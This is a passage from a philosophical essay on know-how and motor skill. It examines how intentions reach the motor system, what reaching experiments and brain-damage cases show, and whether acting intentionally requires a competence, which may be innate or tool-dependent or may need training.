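Pavese and Noë also disagree about whether knowledge of facts explains abilities or depends on them. Pavese holds that having the concept of red explains why someone can tell red from other colours. Noë thinks that having the concept consists in being disposed to apply it to red things. He adds that not every concept can consist in knowledge of further propositions, because that would lead to a regress, and concludes that all knowledge of facts depends on abilities.

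Both explanations are partly right about the multiplying machine. It can multiply because it has the program, but it can use the program only because it can already add. If human skill is similar, an intellectualist can maintain that a representation explains why Ruth's movements make up a minuet, though a follower of Ryle can add that it does so only by drawing on abilities that don't consist in representing anything further. The competence claim is then correct that Ruth's wish to play needs a competence, but part of that competence may be another representation.

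But the model doesn't support the requirement that the competence be trained. The machine's makers built in its ability to add, and it acquired the ability to multiply as soon as someone loaded the program. People can't learn the piano like that, but Pavese's definition of a practical sense doesn't rule out learning that way. On her account, practice may be how people come to represent a task practically, without being part of what it is to represent it practically.

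## How an intention reaches the motor system

Ruth intends to play the minuet, and her motor system determines how her fingers will move. Philosophers who disagree about know-how mostly agree on this, but they have trouble explaining how the intention leads to the movements. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, called this the interface problem. The answer bears on the competence claim, which is too strong if an intention can reach the motor system through any connection that needs no practice. If intentions can reach it only through connections built by practice, then training is part of how goals move the body.

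### Two representations that have to agree

The problem arises from four claims:

1. Some motor representations specify outcomes, as intentions do.
2. Intentions and motor representations differ in format.
3. Because of this difference, no single planning process can combine them.
4. When both guide the same action, the outcomes they specify usually agree, and this is no accident.

Some motor activity goes with the outcome of a movement rather than with particular joint angles or muscle contractions. Researchers have tested this by keeping the outcome the same while changing the movement. A person closes her hand to grasp something with ordinary pliers but opens it to do so with reverse pliers, and some motor activity goes with the grasping in both cases. Other studies keep the movement the same and change the outcome, for example by comparing grasping an object to eat it with grasping it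 to put it somewhere.

Such activity represents outcomes only if it also helps to guide movement. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that it does, because information about outcomes is useful to the motor system. For example, the best way to grasp a heavy frying pan depends on whether the cook is going to carry it or empty it. The motor system also has to predict the results of movements so that it can correct them, and predicting them joint by joint would be very demanding, since a hand has more than 20 degrees of freedom. This is good evidence for the first claim, although it partly relies on the assumption that the motor system does what would be useful.

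The second claim depends on the difference between a representation's content and its format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can describe the same route to the station, but it's easier to count the river crossings on the map. Butterfill and Sinigaglia point to similar differences in what people find easy or hard, mostly in studies of imagined movement, and infer that motor representations have their own format. Intentions, by contrast, can have contents that only something like a sentence could express. For example, someone can intend to cross seven different bridges within 48 hours without having decided which ones.

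Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, denies that the third claim follows from the second. A city map combines lines with street names, and people read them together. Differences in format therefore don't rule out a process that uses both formats. But a person can read the map only because she knows how the names relate to the lines. Anyone who rejects the third claim still has to explain what relates intentions to movements.

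Butterfill and Sinigaglia illustrate the fourth claim with someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge her into freezing water. She sees a lever on her right and a button on her left. She decides the lever gives her a better chance, so she reaches for it, grasps it and pulls. Her intention didn't include reaching or the shape of her grip, but both fit what she intended.

Seeing the lever can't be the whole explanation, because she would have seen it just as well if she had chosen the button. Perhaps the intention causes a motor representation with suitable content. Butterfill and Sinigaglia object that something would then have to translate the intention's format into the motor representation's, and that nobody knew anything about such a process or even how to investigate it. Christensen thinks this is a reason to investigate translation, which motor control researchers had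 commonly assumed occurs. He seems right, since not knowing how a process works is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

### Thinking "Do that!"

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution avoids translation. Someone who points at a map and says "Follow this route!" doesn't have to describe the route, because the map shows it. They suggest that an intention can likewise contain a concept that refers to an action by deferring to a motor representation of it. A surgeon might mentally rehearse different ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, find one that works and think "Do that!" The motor representation in her rehearsal would then determine what "that" refers to.

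The surgeon doesn't need to rehearse the grip every time, just as someone who has seen a route on a map can think about it after losing the map. But she does need some experience of acting, real or imagined, to acquire such concepts. She can then combine familiar actions into new ones. The experience required is much less than training. Tom has hardly practised the piano, but he has pressed its keys, so he could have such a concept of pressing a key.

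Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie object that the agent must already know which motor representation to pick out, and that knowing this would itself require translation. Shepherd finds this objection compelling in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (2017). Butterfill and Sinigaglia could reply that the surgeon picks out the grip by its results, because she has just rehearsed it successfully. That seems reasonable while the rehearsal is fresh, but when she intends to use the same grip next week, the right motor representation has to become active again. Similarly, a note can refer to the right route as "the route on the map in the drawer", but the reader has to get the map out to follow it. Deference may explain what the surgeon's intention is about, but not how it moves her hand.

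### The birthday cartwheel

Mylopoulos and Pacherie think that practice connects intentions to the motor system. On their view, an intention that guides movement contains an executable action concept, a concept of an action that the agent can perform. Most people have a concept of tail wagging that they can apply to dogs, but nobody can use it to wag a tail. An executable concept requires a motor schema, which stores the general form of an action and leaves its details open. A schema for throwing could leave open the force and direction, which the motor system would set for each throw and adjust using sensory feedback. People acquire these schemas by a kind of Bayesian learning, in which the motor system starts with expectations about the effects of movements and revises them after each attempt.

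*Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) revisits a model that separates distal, proximal and motor intentions, which work at different levels of control. In one of Mylopoulos and Pacherie's examples, Frédérique intends to celebrate her next birthday by cartwheeling around her house. She can't do a cartwheel yet, so she has no executable concept of one. They allow that her intention can still be rational, provided that she plans to learn in time. The intention is distal, because it is about what she will do later. It can lead her to find a teacher, keep her evenings free and practise on the lawn, all of which she can already do, but it can't guide a cartwheel. If she skipped her lessons, the intention might still lead her to attempt one on her birthday, but she would fall after putting her hands on the grass and briefly lifting her feet.

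Frédérique may move the garden chairs out of the way and invite her friends to watch. Those plans make sense only if she intends to do cartwheels, which counts against the objection that she intends only to *learn* how. So she can intend an action before she has the competence for it, but she needs that competence before her intention can guide the action. Defenders of the Background view can accept both claims.

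Learning also has to connect what Frédérique intended in January with what she does in June. In January, she could think of a cartwheel only as a spectator does. By June, she has an executable concept, which must be a concept of the same action. Her teacher can help by telling her when she has got it right, or she can compare a video of herself with one of a gymnast. Without such a check, practice might give her a fluent movement that wasn't a cartwheel.

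If only executable concepts can guide movement, someone learning to do a cartwheel has to start with ones she already has, such as those for putting her hands down and kicking up her legs. She presumably learned these too, but not every concept can be learned from earlier learned ones. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that the motor system has built-in constraints that shape what people learn. So on their view, cartwheels and minuets require training, but not every movement that a goal could produce does.

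Shepherd objects that Mylopoulos and Pacherie's account doesn't explain how concepts connect to motor schemas. Frédérique can reason with her concept of a cartwheel, while her schema for it seems to be in a motor format. Christensen adds that a simple association can only join representations that already exist, but skilled people fluently do things they have never done before, as when Ruth plays an unfamiliar bar at sight. Schemas partly explain this, since one schema covers many cases. But if Ruth wants to play the bar slightly more softly, something has to turn "slightly more softly" into a force for her fingers. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that attention helps to select such values, but Shepherd thinks this describes the step without explaining it.

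### Intentions that are partly in motor format

Shepherd's solution is that an intention can have contents in both formats. Ruth's intention to play the repeat quietly might include both a thought she could put into words and a motor specification of a lighter touch. The first part would connect with her reasoning and the second with her motor system. An intention about next year needs only the first part.

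Shepherd thinks it plausible that an intention to perform an unfamiliar action immediately needs contents in a motor format. Once the action is familiar, an abstract intention such as "grasp my mug" may be enough, because repetition has linked it to stored schemas. If so, training provides a shortcut, and intentions must be able to move the body in some other way before that training.

Shepherd considers the objection that this only moves the problem inside the intention, since the two kinds of content still have to fit together. He answers that people combine different formats in many kinds of thinking, so everyone has to explain how this happens. He suggests that people learn to do it, perhaps starting from a simple "motor vocabulary" present at birth. He therefore accepts some translation between formats. Christensen replies that if translation is possible, a translated intention could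 move the body without containing any motor content, so it's unclear why an intention would need both formats.

In *On the Interface Between Action Concepts and Intentions to Act*, Zipoli Caiani and Ferretti hold that an executable concept, such as Ruth's concept of a trill, is a component of a sentence-like intention but is built in the same format as motor representations. If so, part of the intention needs no translation into motor format. They appeal to evidence that the motor system represents action concepts as well as the outcomes of actions. A critic could ask whether motor activity makes up the concept or only accompanies it, because a learned association between a separate concept and the motor system could also produce such activity. Even on this view, Frédérique has to connect an ordinary concept to an executable one, because she has some concept of a cartwheel before she has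 a motor representation of one.

Ellen Fridland is less concerned with the format of intentions than with which ones reach the motor system. She distinguishes general intentions, which specify an end, from practical intentions, which specify the means. A cook who intends to make tomato sauce also intends to chop some tomatoes. Chopping them then becomes an end, for which the cook chooses a knife and a way of holding it. The plan gets more detailed at each level until a practical intention directs the motor system. Fridland accepts that people can plan in images as well as sentences, and she doesn't find translation between formats mysterious.

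According to Fridland, training improves both practical intentions and motor control. A beginner and an expert on a ski lift may share the general intention to ski down the slope, but the expert has a better plan. Motor control can also differ when the plans are the same. All the swimmers in a race intend to dive when they hear the gun, but some get off the block sooner. This distinction helps describe Ruth's advantage over Tom, who has a list of keys but few good practical intentions about how to move between them, but it doesn't explain how the most detailed of Ruth's practical intentions reaches her fingers.

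### A correct strategy and a drifting hand

Experiments on reaching provide some evidence about where intentions reach the motor system. Participants try to hit a target on a screen with a cursor. They can't see the hand that controls it, and the computer rotates the cursor's path away from the hand's, often by 45 degrees. People usually adjust gradually, without being told about the rotation.

In 2006, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer let participants make a few reaches with the rotated cursor and then told them about the rotation. The screen showed landmarks every 45 degrees, so participants could aim at the one beside the target. According to Shepherd, aiming there corrected their errors immediately. But as the 80-trial study continued, their hands began to drift and the cursor missed the target again, even though they knew the right strategy.

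Suppose the computer turns the cursor's path 45 degrees to the left. A participant aims 45 degrees to the right of the target, and the cursor hits it. But her motor system predicted that the cursor would go where she aimed, so it treats the 45-degree difference as an error and corrects it by sending her hand further right. After ten degrees of correction, she still aims at 45 degrees, but her hand goes to 55 and the cursor lands ten degrees to the right of the target. To hit the target again, she would have to aim at 35 degrees.

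Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry repeated the experiment in 2011 with 320 trials, and by the end participants had almost eliminated the error. Some said afterwards that they had changed where they aimed. These results suggest that two processes respond to different errors. The implicit process responds when feedback differs from what the motor system predicted, even if the cursor hits the target, while the deliberate process responds to whether the person hit what she meant to hit.

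Mazzoni and Krakauer concluded that the motor system had overridden the participants' strategy. Fridland thinks this is an overstatement, because the participants intended both to hit the target and to aim at the landmark as a means of doing so. As the cursor drifted away from the target, it moved towards the landmark, so the motor system was following their practical intention, which was to aim at the landmark.

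A 2016 study by Kevin Day and colleagues supports this interpretation. Participants said where they were aiming before each reach. On some trials, the experimenters removed the landmarks and visual feedback and asked participants to aim straight at a target, so that any difference between the target and the hand's path would measure implicit learning. This learning was greatest in the direction where a participant had most often aimed, even though the hand had gone elsewhere, and it decreased for targets farther from the aimed direction.

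Shepherd argues that the motor system could use a person's aim in this way only if her intention specified the aim in a motor format. But the results would be the same if some process translated the aim into that format. He also argues that the participants in Taylor and Ivry's study overrode their motor representations instead of deferring to them, which would count against Butterfill and Sinigaglia. They could answer that a participant who changes her aim intends a different reach, and that her new intention still refers to this reach through a motor representation. These experiments show that the motor system uses a person's intended aim, but they don't settle which solution is correct.

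The immediate correction is more useful for assessing the competence claim. Participants hadn't practised this strategy, but a few words of instruction changed the direction of their next reach. That is hard to explain if each intention needs its own trained association with a movement. A general connection between intention and movement that accepts new directions would explain it better. Such a connection might still depend on earlier training, because participants had been reaching for things since infancy.

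The drift shows that repetition doesn't always serve the agent's goal. The participant became worse at hitting the target because her motor system became better at sending the cursor where she aimed. If Ruth's motor system worked only this way, it could keep adjusting her touch while the music got worse. So her competence must include noticing how the minuet sounds and changing what she is trying to do with her hands.

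### Evidence from brain damage

Surgery on the patient known as HM removed his medial temporal lobes and left him unable to form new conscious memories. In 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he could still learn motor skills. In her best-known task, he traced the outline of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done the task before.

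Christensen describes this finding as an important source of the view that conscious thought and motor control belong to largely separate systems. But HM still had to intend to trace the star. Stanley and Krakauer point out that he was given instructions each time, so the case doesn't show that people can exercise motor skill without knowing what to do. The case shows that an intention can draw on an improvement the person knows nothing about. On the third day, HM presumably understood "trace the star" much as he had on the first, but the same intention produced better tracing.

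HM didn't consciously remember his earlier drawing sessions. This is a difficulty for Butterfill and Sinigaglia, who say that an agent acquires the right concepts through experience of acting and may need some memory to keep them. They could reply that unconscious memory is enough, or that HM used concepts of drawing he already had. If he used old concepts, practice must have changed the movements those concepts produced, much as Mylopoulos and Pacherie think practice changes a schema.

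Two disorders of vision also seemed to show that thought is separate from motor control. Damage to the dorsal stream, a visual pathway, can cause optic ataxia, in which people can recognise an object such as a cup and intend to pick it up, but reach for it inaccurately. People with visual agnosia, which can result from damage to another pathway, the ventral stream, have trouble recognising objects but seem to reach for and grasp them normally.

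Later findings made the contrast less clear. People with optic ataxia have this difficulty only in peripheral vision, where DF, a much-studied patient with visual agnosia, also points inaccurately. David Carey and colleagues found in 1996 that DF often had trouble choosing the right part of an everyday object to grasp, such as its handle, even though the grasp itself was normal. Choosing the handle is part of planning the movement, and it seems to depend on recognising what the object is for.

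Christensen takes this as evidence that conscious vision and knowledge of objects contribute to motor planning. He also cites a study in which Matthias Weigelt and colleagues had people open drawers and turn over cups to memorise letters written underneath. Handling the cups and drawers worsened their memory for the letters, which suggests that planning movements uses working memory, the system that holds information for current thought.

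Both findings make it less plausible that thought supplies only a goal and a separate motor system does all the planning. They don't show that a single process combines the two formats, since two processes could compete for attention without sharing any representations. The patients also provide little evidence about training. They had used their hands for years before their brain damage, so any connections they lost could have been learned or innate.

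### Connections built during development

Christensen argues that the brain builds the connections between thought and movement during development and while people learn skills. The brain needs only useful connections and doesn't have to be able to turn every possible intention into a movement. An infant's first actions are very simple, so there is little to connect at first, and more complex connections can build on earlier ones. The simplest rule for building connections is to strengthen links between cells that are active at the same time.

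A stronger mechanism is at work in young owls, which locate prey by sight and hearing. An owl fitted with spectacles that shift its view to one side misjudges where things are at first, but it recovers over several weeks as its map of where sounds come from shifts to match its visual map. The owl's brain can keep the two systems aligned even for places where no particular sound and sight have ever occurred together. However, both maps represent space, so aligning them may be much easier than connecting Ruth's intention to play more softly with the movements of her hands.

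Christensen proposes that the brain divides the large gap between intention and movement into smaller ones. Someone who wants to express an idea first settles on a sentence, then on words, then on sounds and finally on movements of the mouth. Each step connects similar representations, although an idea has little in common with a movement of the tongue. Translation seems more credible in these steps than through a single mechanism that has to process both thoughts and muscle commands. But this is still a proposal, and most of his evidence about how connections form comes from sensory systems.

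A study by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, which Shepherd describes, supports the idea that people build connections at the levels they practise. Typists who averaged 68 words a minute saw four-letter words and typed either the whole word or only the letters that belonged to one hand. They were much slower and less accurate when typing only one hand's letters. They understood the instruction and had practised every keystroke, but they had learned to go from words to sequences of keys without learning which hand typed which letter. They could still do the task, perhaps by imagining the keyboard or testing a finger, so a trained connection made typing fluent but wasn't necessary for acting on the intention.

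### Which solutions require training

"Learned" and "trained" aren't quite the same. An infant waving her arms may be building connections between what she wants and how she moves, but she isn't practising in the sense that Ruth does. The six solutions give learning different jobs:

| Solution | What learning does | Must the connection be trained? |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that defer to motor representations | Experience of acting supplies the concepts | No; some experience is enough |
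| Executable action concepts | Practice builds the motor schemas | Yes for skills, but learning starts from built-in constraints |
| Intentions in two formats | Practice provides shortcuts for familiar actions | No; unfamiliar actions rely on motor contents in the intention |
| Action concepts in motor format | Learning supplies executable concepts of new actions | For new skills, probably; for simple movements, the view is neutral |
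| Practical intentions | Practice improves both plans and motor control | Yes for skill; the view leaves simple movements open |
| Connections built in development | Development and skill learning build the connections | They must be learned, though early ones may not need deliberate practice |

An experiment could separate some of these possibilities by giving adults the same goal and the same information but different practice. The participants could wear a glove that turns finger postures into cursor movements, so that nobody begins with a connection between the goal and the movement. One group practises steering the cursor to targets. A second group spends the same time copying pictures of the same postures with the cursor switched off, then learns from a list which posture moves the cursor where. A third group gets only the list. All three groups then steer to targets as quickly as they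 can.

If experience of the movements is enough, the second group should do about as well as the first as soon as its members have learned the list. If people have to practise the movements as ways of reaching the goal, the second group should start badly and improve gradually, even though its members have already experienced the movements and know the list. The experiment should also include targets nobody has practised. The first group should steer to these almost as well as to the old ones if it has learned a general connection, but its training should not help if it has learned only simple associations.

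This experiment would test whether new skills need trained connections, but not whether every connection does, because the adults would already know how to move their fingers when they wanted to. To find out whether the connection between wanting to move and moving has to be learned, researchers would need to study infants who had had little practice, and show that an early movement was goal-directed and not a reflex. An infant can't report her goal, so they would have to infer it from how she changed her movement when the target moved. If she did this reliably on her first attempts, a goal would have moved her body without training.

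## Whether acting intentionally requires knowing how

Many philosophers accept that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension* (Carter and Andrada 2024) illustrates this principle with a trial. A prosecutor claims that the defendant intentionally hacked into government servers, and the defence lawyer answers that her client doesn't know how to hack or even write code. If the lawyer is right, that counts heavily against the charge. An infant who reached for a moving toy on purpose the first time she tried would either already know how to reach or be an exception to the principle.

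Intellectualists and their opponents both accept the principle that acting intentionally requires knowing how, but they explain it differently. Intellectualists say that someone who acts intentionally follows some way of doing the thing, and her know-how is her knowledge that this is a way to do it. Followers of Ryle say that she has an ability and exercises it in acting. Both explanations help to distinguish intentional success from luck. Someone who pulls the lever of a fair slot machine to win the jackpot, and wins it, hasn't won it intentionally. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, says this is because the player doesn't know how to win the jackpot. Not everyone accepts the principle. Kirley cites Kieran Setiya as a dissenter, though Carter and Andrada list him among its defenders.

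The principle limits what people can do intentionally, but they can still intend to do things they don't yet know how to do. Frédérique intended in January to do cartwheels on her birthday, long before she knew how. Similarly, Russell thinks in *Acting as a Reason* that it is perfectly rational to intend to dance the tango at one's wedding before knowing how, since the intention would normally lead one to learn.

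### Knowing what one is doing

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a different requirement in *Intention* (1957). She held that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, and called this practical knowledge. In an example of Russell's, a man sits on his phone and it dials a friend. He is calling her, but not intentionally. He learns that he is calling someone when he hears the ringing, but that doesn't make the call intentional. The call would still be unintentional if he happened to decide to call her at the moment he sat down, because the phone would have dialled anyway. So practical knowledge has to do more than accompany an action. Anscombe described it as "the cause of what it understands", and thought that people have it without observing themselves.

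What we know normally depends on the facts and doesn't produce them, so it is hard to see how knowledge could produce an action. Some philosophers answer that an intention is a belief that one is doing something, and that this belief makes itself true. But when someone forms an intention she hasn't started to act, so she has little evidence for the belief, and holding it because she wants it to be true looks like wishful thinking. Setiya replied in 2008 that the agent's know-how entitles her to the belief. Russell doubts this. Suppose a baker knows how to make both bread and biscuits, but has time for only one. Her know-how supports either belief equally, so it can't explain why preferring bread entitles her to believe that she is making bread.

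*I Do What Happens* (2020) argues that two recent interpretations of Anscombe fail to explain how practical knowledge can produce an action and still not rest on observation, and that any adequate explanation has to appeal to know-how or skill. One of Anscombe's own examples suggests why. She imagined writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes closed. She knows what she is writing without looking, and her thought of the words guides the chalk, but only because she can write. A child who hadn't learned to write could have the same thought, but it wouldn't shape any letters, and he would have to open his eyes to find out what he had drawn.

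If this is right, even an agent's knowledge of her own action affects her body through a competence. But knowing how to act and knowing that one is acting are still separate requirements. Anscombe still knew how to write when she was asleep, but she could know that she was writing only while she was doing it. If the chalk had left no mark, she would still have known how to write, but she couldn't have known that she was writing on the board, because she wouldn't have been.

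### The man with the carbon paper

In Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe, from 1978, a man presses hard as he writes on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether the impression is reaching the bottom sheet, and isn't confident that it is. If it is, Davidson thought, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. In that case he is doing something intentionally without knowing that he is doing it.

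Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that this depends on what happens next. Normally the man would look at the bottom sheet, take out the good copies and write again on the rest until he had ten. He can then know all along that he is making ten copies, just as someone can know that she is driving to a friend's house even while taking a wrong turn. If he has only one attempt, he doesn't know that he is making ten copies. But Thompson and Small say he then doesn't make them intentionally either, because his success is like winning a lottery.

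Kirley agrees that luck can prevent a success from being intentional, but thinks that Thompson and Small confuse luck with surprise. Suppose you choose a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. You will win five times out of six, so winning won't surprise you, but you don't win intentionally. Suppose instead that a dancer has mastered a difficult step in practice but panics at the recital, convinced that she will get it wrong. If she gets it right, she will be surprised, but she will have done it intentionally.

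The dancer knows how to do the step even though she doubts that she can. Kirley also describes Michelle, who hasn't practised for a long time and wonders whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*. She can sensibly sit down at the piano to find out. If knowing how to do something always put someone in a position to know that they knew how, her uncertainty would be irrational. So the man with one attempt may know how to make ten copies without knowing that he does, and if his know-how produces the copies, he makes them intentionally.

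Kirley tests this by asking whether it makes sense to call the man's choice of method, and how he carries it out, clever or stupid given his goal. Peter, a chess player, fails this test. He remembers two procedures for an endgame and knows that exactly one forces checkmate, but he has no time to work out which. He picks one arbitrarily, and it happens to be right. Since it would be a mistake to call his choice smart, Kirley concludes that he didn't checkmate his opponent intentionally. The man with the carbon paper passes the test. He presses hard because he has only one attempt, and he writes as competently as he would if making two copies.

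Kirley's test sorts the cases well, but it won't persuade someone who rejects the know-how principle. Kirley holds that calling a choice clever or stupid already assumes that the person knows how to do the thing, so a dissenter could say that the test merely applies the principle. The verdict on Davidson's man also depends on details that Davidson left out. Kirley allows that the man might not be exercising know-how if making ten copies takes all the force his muscles can produce and he can't reliably produce that much.

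### A batter who usually fails

In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) choose the baseball player Albert Pujols as an example of an agent nobody can call merely lucky. A batter gets a base hit if he hits the ball into the field and reaches first base before the fielders can stop him. Pitches often arrive at 80 to 100 miles an hour and curve in different ways. In 2003 the average major-league player had a batting average of .263, or about 26 hits in every 100 official turns, while Pujols had an average of .359.

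Suppose the baseball player Pujols means to get a hit and believes he is getting one. He swings with great control, and the ball lands safely. Shepherd and Carter think he gets the hit intentionally, because years of practice explain why he succeeds more often than other players. But they don't think he knows, as he swings, that he is getting a hit. He fails nearly two times out of three, and a fielder could easily have caught the ball. Many philosophers hold that someone knows a fact only if she couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Intentional action allows more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge does. The same is true of ordinary tasks, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down the side of the bowl.

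Small's account has particular trouble with Pujols. Small holds that when someone does something intentionally, success will be no accident and failure will be "some accident". That fits a man who can keep making copies until he has ten. But Pujols can fail to get a hit without making a mistake and without anything unusual happening. Denying that he ever gets a hit intentionally would make it hard to say that any professional does.

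Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese defended a version of Anscombe's requirement in 2021. They hold that whenever someone does something intentionally, she knows that she is doing it, and that she knows this in virtue of knowing how to do it. They were answering an argument by Juan Piñeros Glasscock about Sisyphus, who mops a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier:

1. If Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floor at a given moment, he knows at that moment that he is intentionally cleaning it.
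2. If he knows this, he is still intentionally cleaning it a millisecond later, since otherwise he could too easily have been wrong.
3. So if he is intentionally cleaning the floor at the start, he is intentionally cleaning it at the end.

By the end, Sisyphus is only moving dirty water around, so the conclusion is false. Piñeros Glasscock takes the first premise to be the false one. On Beddor and Pavese's version, Sisyphus needs to know only that he is cleaning the floor, not that he is doing so *intentionally*. It follows that he is still cleaning it a millisecond later, but he may no longer be doing so intentionally, so the argument can't be repeated for the next millisecond. This reply wouldn't work for an action that people can only do intentionally, because anyone still doing it would still be doing it intentionally. According to Kirley, Beddor and Pavese deny that there are such actions.

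Their reply addresses the Sisyphus case but not the Pujols case. The argument about Pujols is that he doesn't even know he is getting a hit. This doesn't depend on a gradual change or on whether he knows that he is acting intentionally.

Pavese also offers a defence based on knowledge of probabilities. An archer shoots well on a calm day and hits the target, although a gust of wind could easily have blown the arrow off course. He may not know that he will hit the target, but he can know that this way of shooting is likely enough to succeed in normal conditions. Pavese proposes that anyone who succeeds intentionally must know, of some means, that using it gives them a high enough chance of success. The chance required depends on the task, so Pujols can meet this condition with a chance of about one in three.

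Shepherd and Carter reply with two basketball players. Ticha is a good shooter, but when she has a 50 per cent chance of making a shot, she believes it is nearer 25 per cent. Marcus makes about 35 per cent of his shots but believes that every one is going in. Shepherd and Carter think that both players sometimes score intentionally, though both are wrong about their chances. Pavese could answer that if a 20 per cent chance is enough in basketball, Ticha knows that her chance is at least that good. Ticha also doesn't fit easily with Shepherd's own 2021 account, which says that an agent mustn't believe that her way of acting is unlikely to succeed. Marcus is a better counterexample. He rightly believes that he is likely enough to score, but he would believe it even if he were a terrible shot, so his belief is overconfidence and not knowledge.

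None of this counts against the principle that acting intentionally requires know-how. Pujols clearly knows how to get a hit, and Marcus presumably knows how to shoot. But Pavese's condition is also meant to describe what people know when they know how to do something, so Marcus's case is a problem for her form of intellectualism as well. A follower of Ryle can say that Marcus has the ability to score despite his false opinion of himself.

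Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, defends a requirement between the two. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, though few realise it. Billy, a competent cyclist, says that he starts a right turn by steering right, but when he demonstrates, he steers left and then turns right without noticing the inconsistency. Kearl thinks that Billy turns right intentionally and that in doing so he uses knowledge he can't state. This knowledge connects Billy's reasons to his movements without being a further reason, much as Carroll's pupil needed the ability to infer rather than another premise. An anti-intellectualist could accept nearly all of this and call Billy's knowledge an ability.

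### First attempts and unlearned actions

Pujols had practised for years, and Billy had learned to ride. If know-how always came from practice, the know-how principle would be enough to support the competence claim. First attempts that succeed are the obvious place to look for know-how that didn't come from practice.

Some successes are luck. Kearl describes Al, who has never played darts but enters a bar competition after two beers. His first throw hits the bullseye, and all his others miss. Al intentionally throws the dart at the board, but he doesn't intentionally hit the bullseye. His misses show that he had no competence to exercise.

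Great strength can also make a person's first attempts succeed. In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) imagines El Oso, who is eight feet tall, weighs 575 pounds and takes up boxing late in life. He is slow and not very accurate, but he can take any punch, and his own punches, when they land, break a rib or go straight through his opponent's guard. He has won all 57 fights by knockout. Stanley and Williamson say that great strength can make someone win at boxing despite a lack of skill, but Shepherd thinks El Oso is skilled. He calls this "skill for free", as opposed to skill tuned by practice. On his account, being skilled at an activity means achieving its goals often enough through good plans and control over one's behaviour. El Oso needs only simple plans and little control because he is so strong.

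This is partly a dispute about the word "skill", which Stanley and Krakauer define so that it always involves training. El Oso knocks people out on purpose and can do it again, whether or not we call his gift a skill. His case is therefore a counterexample to the view that competence at something must come from practising that thing, but not to the weaker view that it must come from practice of some kind, because he had been using his arms for decades before he put on boxing gloves.

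In another of Shepherd's examples, the agent has had no practice. It has never met another agent or considered how to defend its burrow. One day it finds an intruder inside. Perceiving a threat sets off processes that lead to a plan of defence, although the agent doesn't think of it as one. Its brow lowers, its lips thin and its nostrils flare, and it turns out to be very reliable at driving intruders away. Shepherd concludes that it knows how to defend the burrow, or at least is skilled at doing so, without having any beliefs about how to do it.

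Shepherd uses this example against intellectualism, but it is also a problem for the requirement of training. If such an agent is possible, a goal can produce action through a competence that nobody has trained. A defender could reply that the lowered brow is a reflex. That depends on how the agent would behave in other circumstances. If it moved to block a second entrance when the intruder tried it, it would be adjusting its behaviour to a goal. If it only scowled at whatever appeared, there would be little reason to credit it with a plan. A defender could also point out that Shepherd made the agent up, but that reply helps only if the competence claim is about how people and animals actually work. A single possible exception would refute the claim that goals *cannot* move action without training.

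Real cases are harder to interpret. A newborn baby can suck, but sucking is at least partly a reflex, and babies have often sucked their thumbs in the womb. A foal usually stands within an hour or two of birth, but it tends to fall over several times first, so its competence may owe something to quick practice. Many spiders spin a good web the first time, without having seen one. They are clearly competent without training, but it is much less clear that they represent the web as a goal rather than just responding to each thread as it comes. We can be confident about the goals of adult humans, but adults have always practised something relevant. These cases don't settle whether any actual goal has moved a body without earlier learning, but they do make it doubtful that the learning has to be *training*, since a foal has no instructor and no programme of exercises.

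### Know-how that depends on tools

Carter and Andrada argue that a competence needn't even be wholly inside the agent. They adapt an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He and Inga both drive from New York to Los Angeles, Inga by a route she has memorised and Otto by one in his notebook. Otto seems to make the trip as intentionally as Inga does. If he must therefore know how to get there, and know-how is knowledge of facts, then some of what he knows is in the notebook, because the route isn't in his head.

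Carter and Andrada give anti-intellectualists a different example, based on the artist Neil Harbisson, who is colour-blind and has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In their example, he chooses good colours for a new museum. His choice seems intentional, unlike that of a colour-blind decorator who picks at random and happens to get a good result. But Harbisson's body can't distinguish the colours without the device, so they conclude that his skill partly resides in it.

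A critic can say that the device is only part of the circumstances in which Harbisson uses his skill, as a piano is for Ruth. Carter and Andrada reply by comparing Harbisson without the device to someone who would be unreliable even with it on. Harbisson still has a skill that the other person lacks, and they think their view explains this better. But the comparison seems to favour the critic, because the difference that remains when both devices are off is presumably that Harbisson has learned what the sounds mean, and that learning is in his head. Their comparison with a cochlear implant is more persuasive. If someone had worn one from birth, it would be odd to deny that it was part of her hearing, and Harbisson's device likewise does much to make colours available to him.

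If know-how can be partly in tools, some of it requires no practice. Otto has the route as soon as he writes it down, but he also has to be able to read, drive and match his notes to the road signs. A notebook listing the piano keys wouldn't help Tom, who already knows the list by heart, because a tool can replace a competence only if it does the part that the agent can't do.

### What would overturn the claim

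The competence claim is consistent with these cases once it is limited to intentional action and no longer requires training. On this version, a goal representation leads someone to do something intentionally only through a competence for doing it. The agent may have been born with this competence, may doubt that she has it, and may depend on a tool for part of it. She also needn't know that she is succeeding.

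A counterexample to this version would be someone who does a thing intentionally without being competent to do it. A hole-in-one in golf comes close. Shepherd and Carter put a professional's chance of making one at about one in 3,000, and they are reluctant to say that even the greatest golfer makes one intentionally. But she does aim at the hole, her choice of club and her swing can be praised or criticized, and her control over the ball helps explain why it goes in. If those facts make the shot intentional, a defender of the claim would have to say that she is competent at making holes-in-one, although she almost never makes one.

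## Whether mental images can move the body

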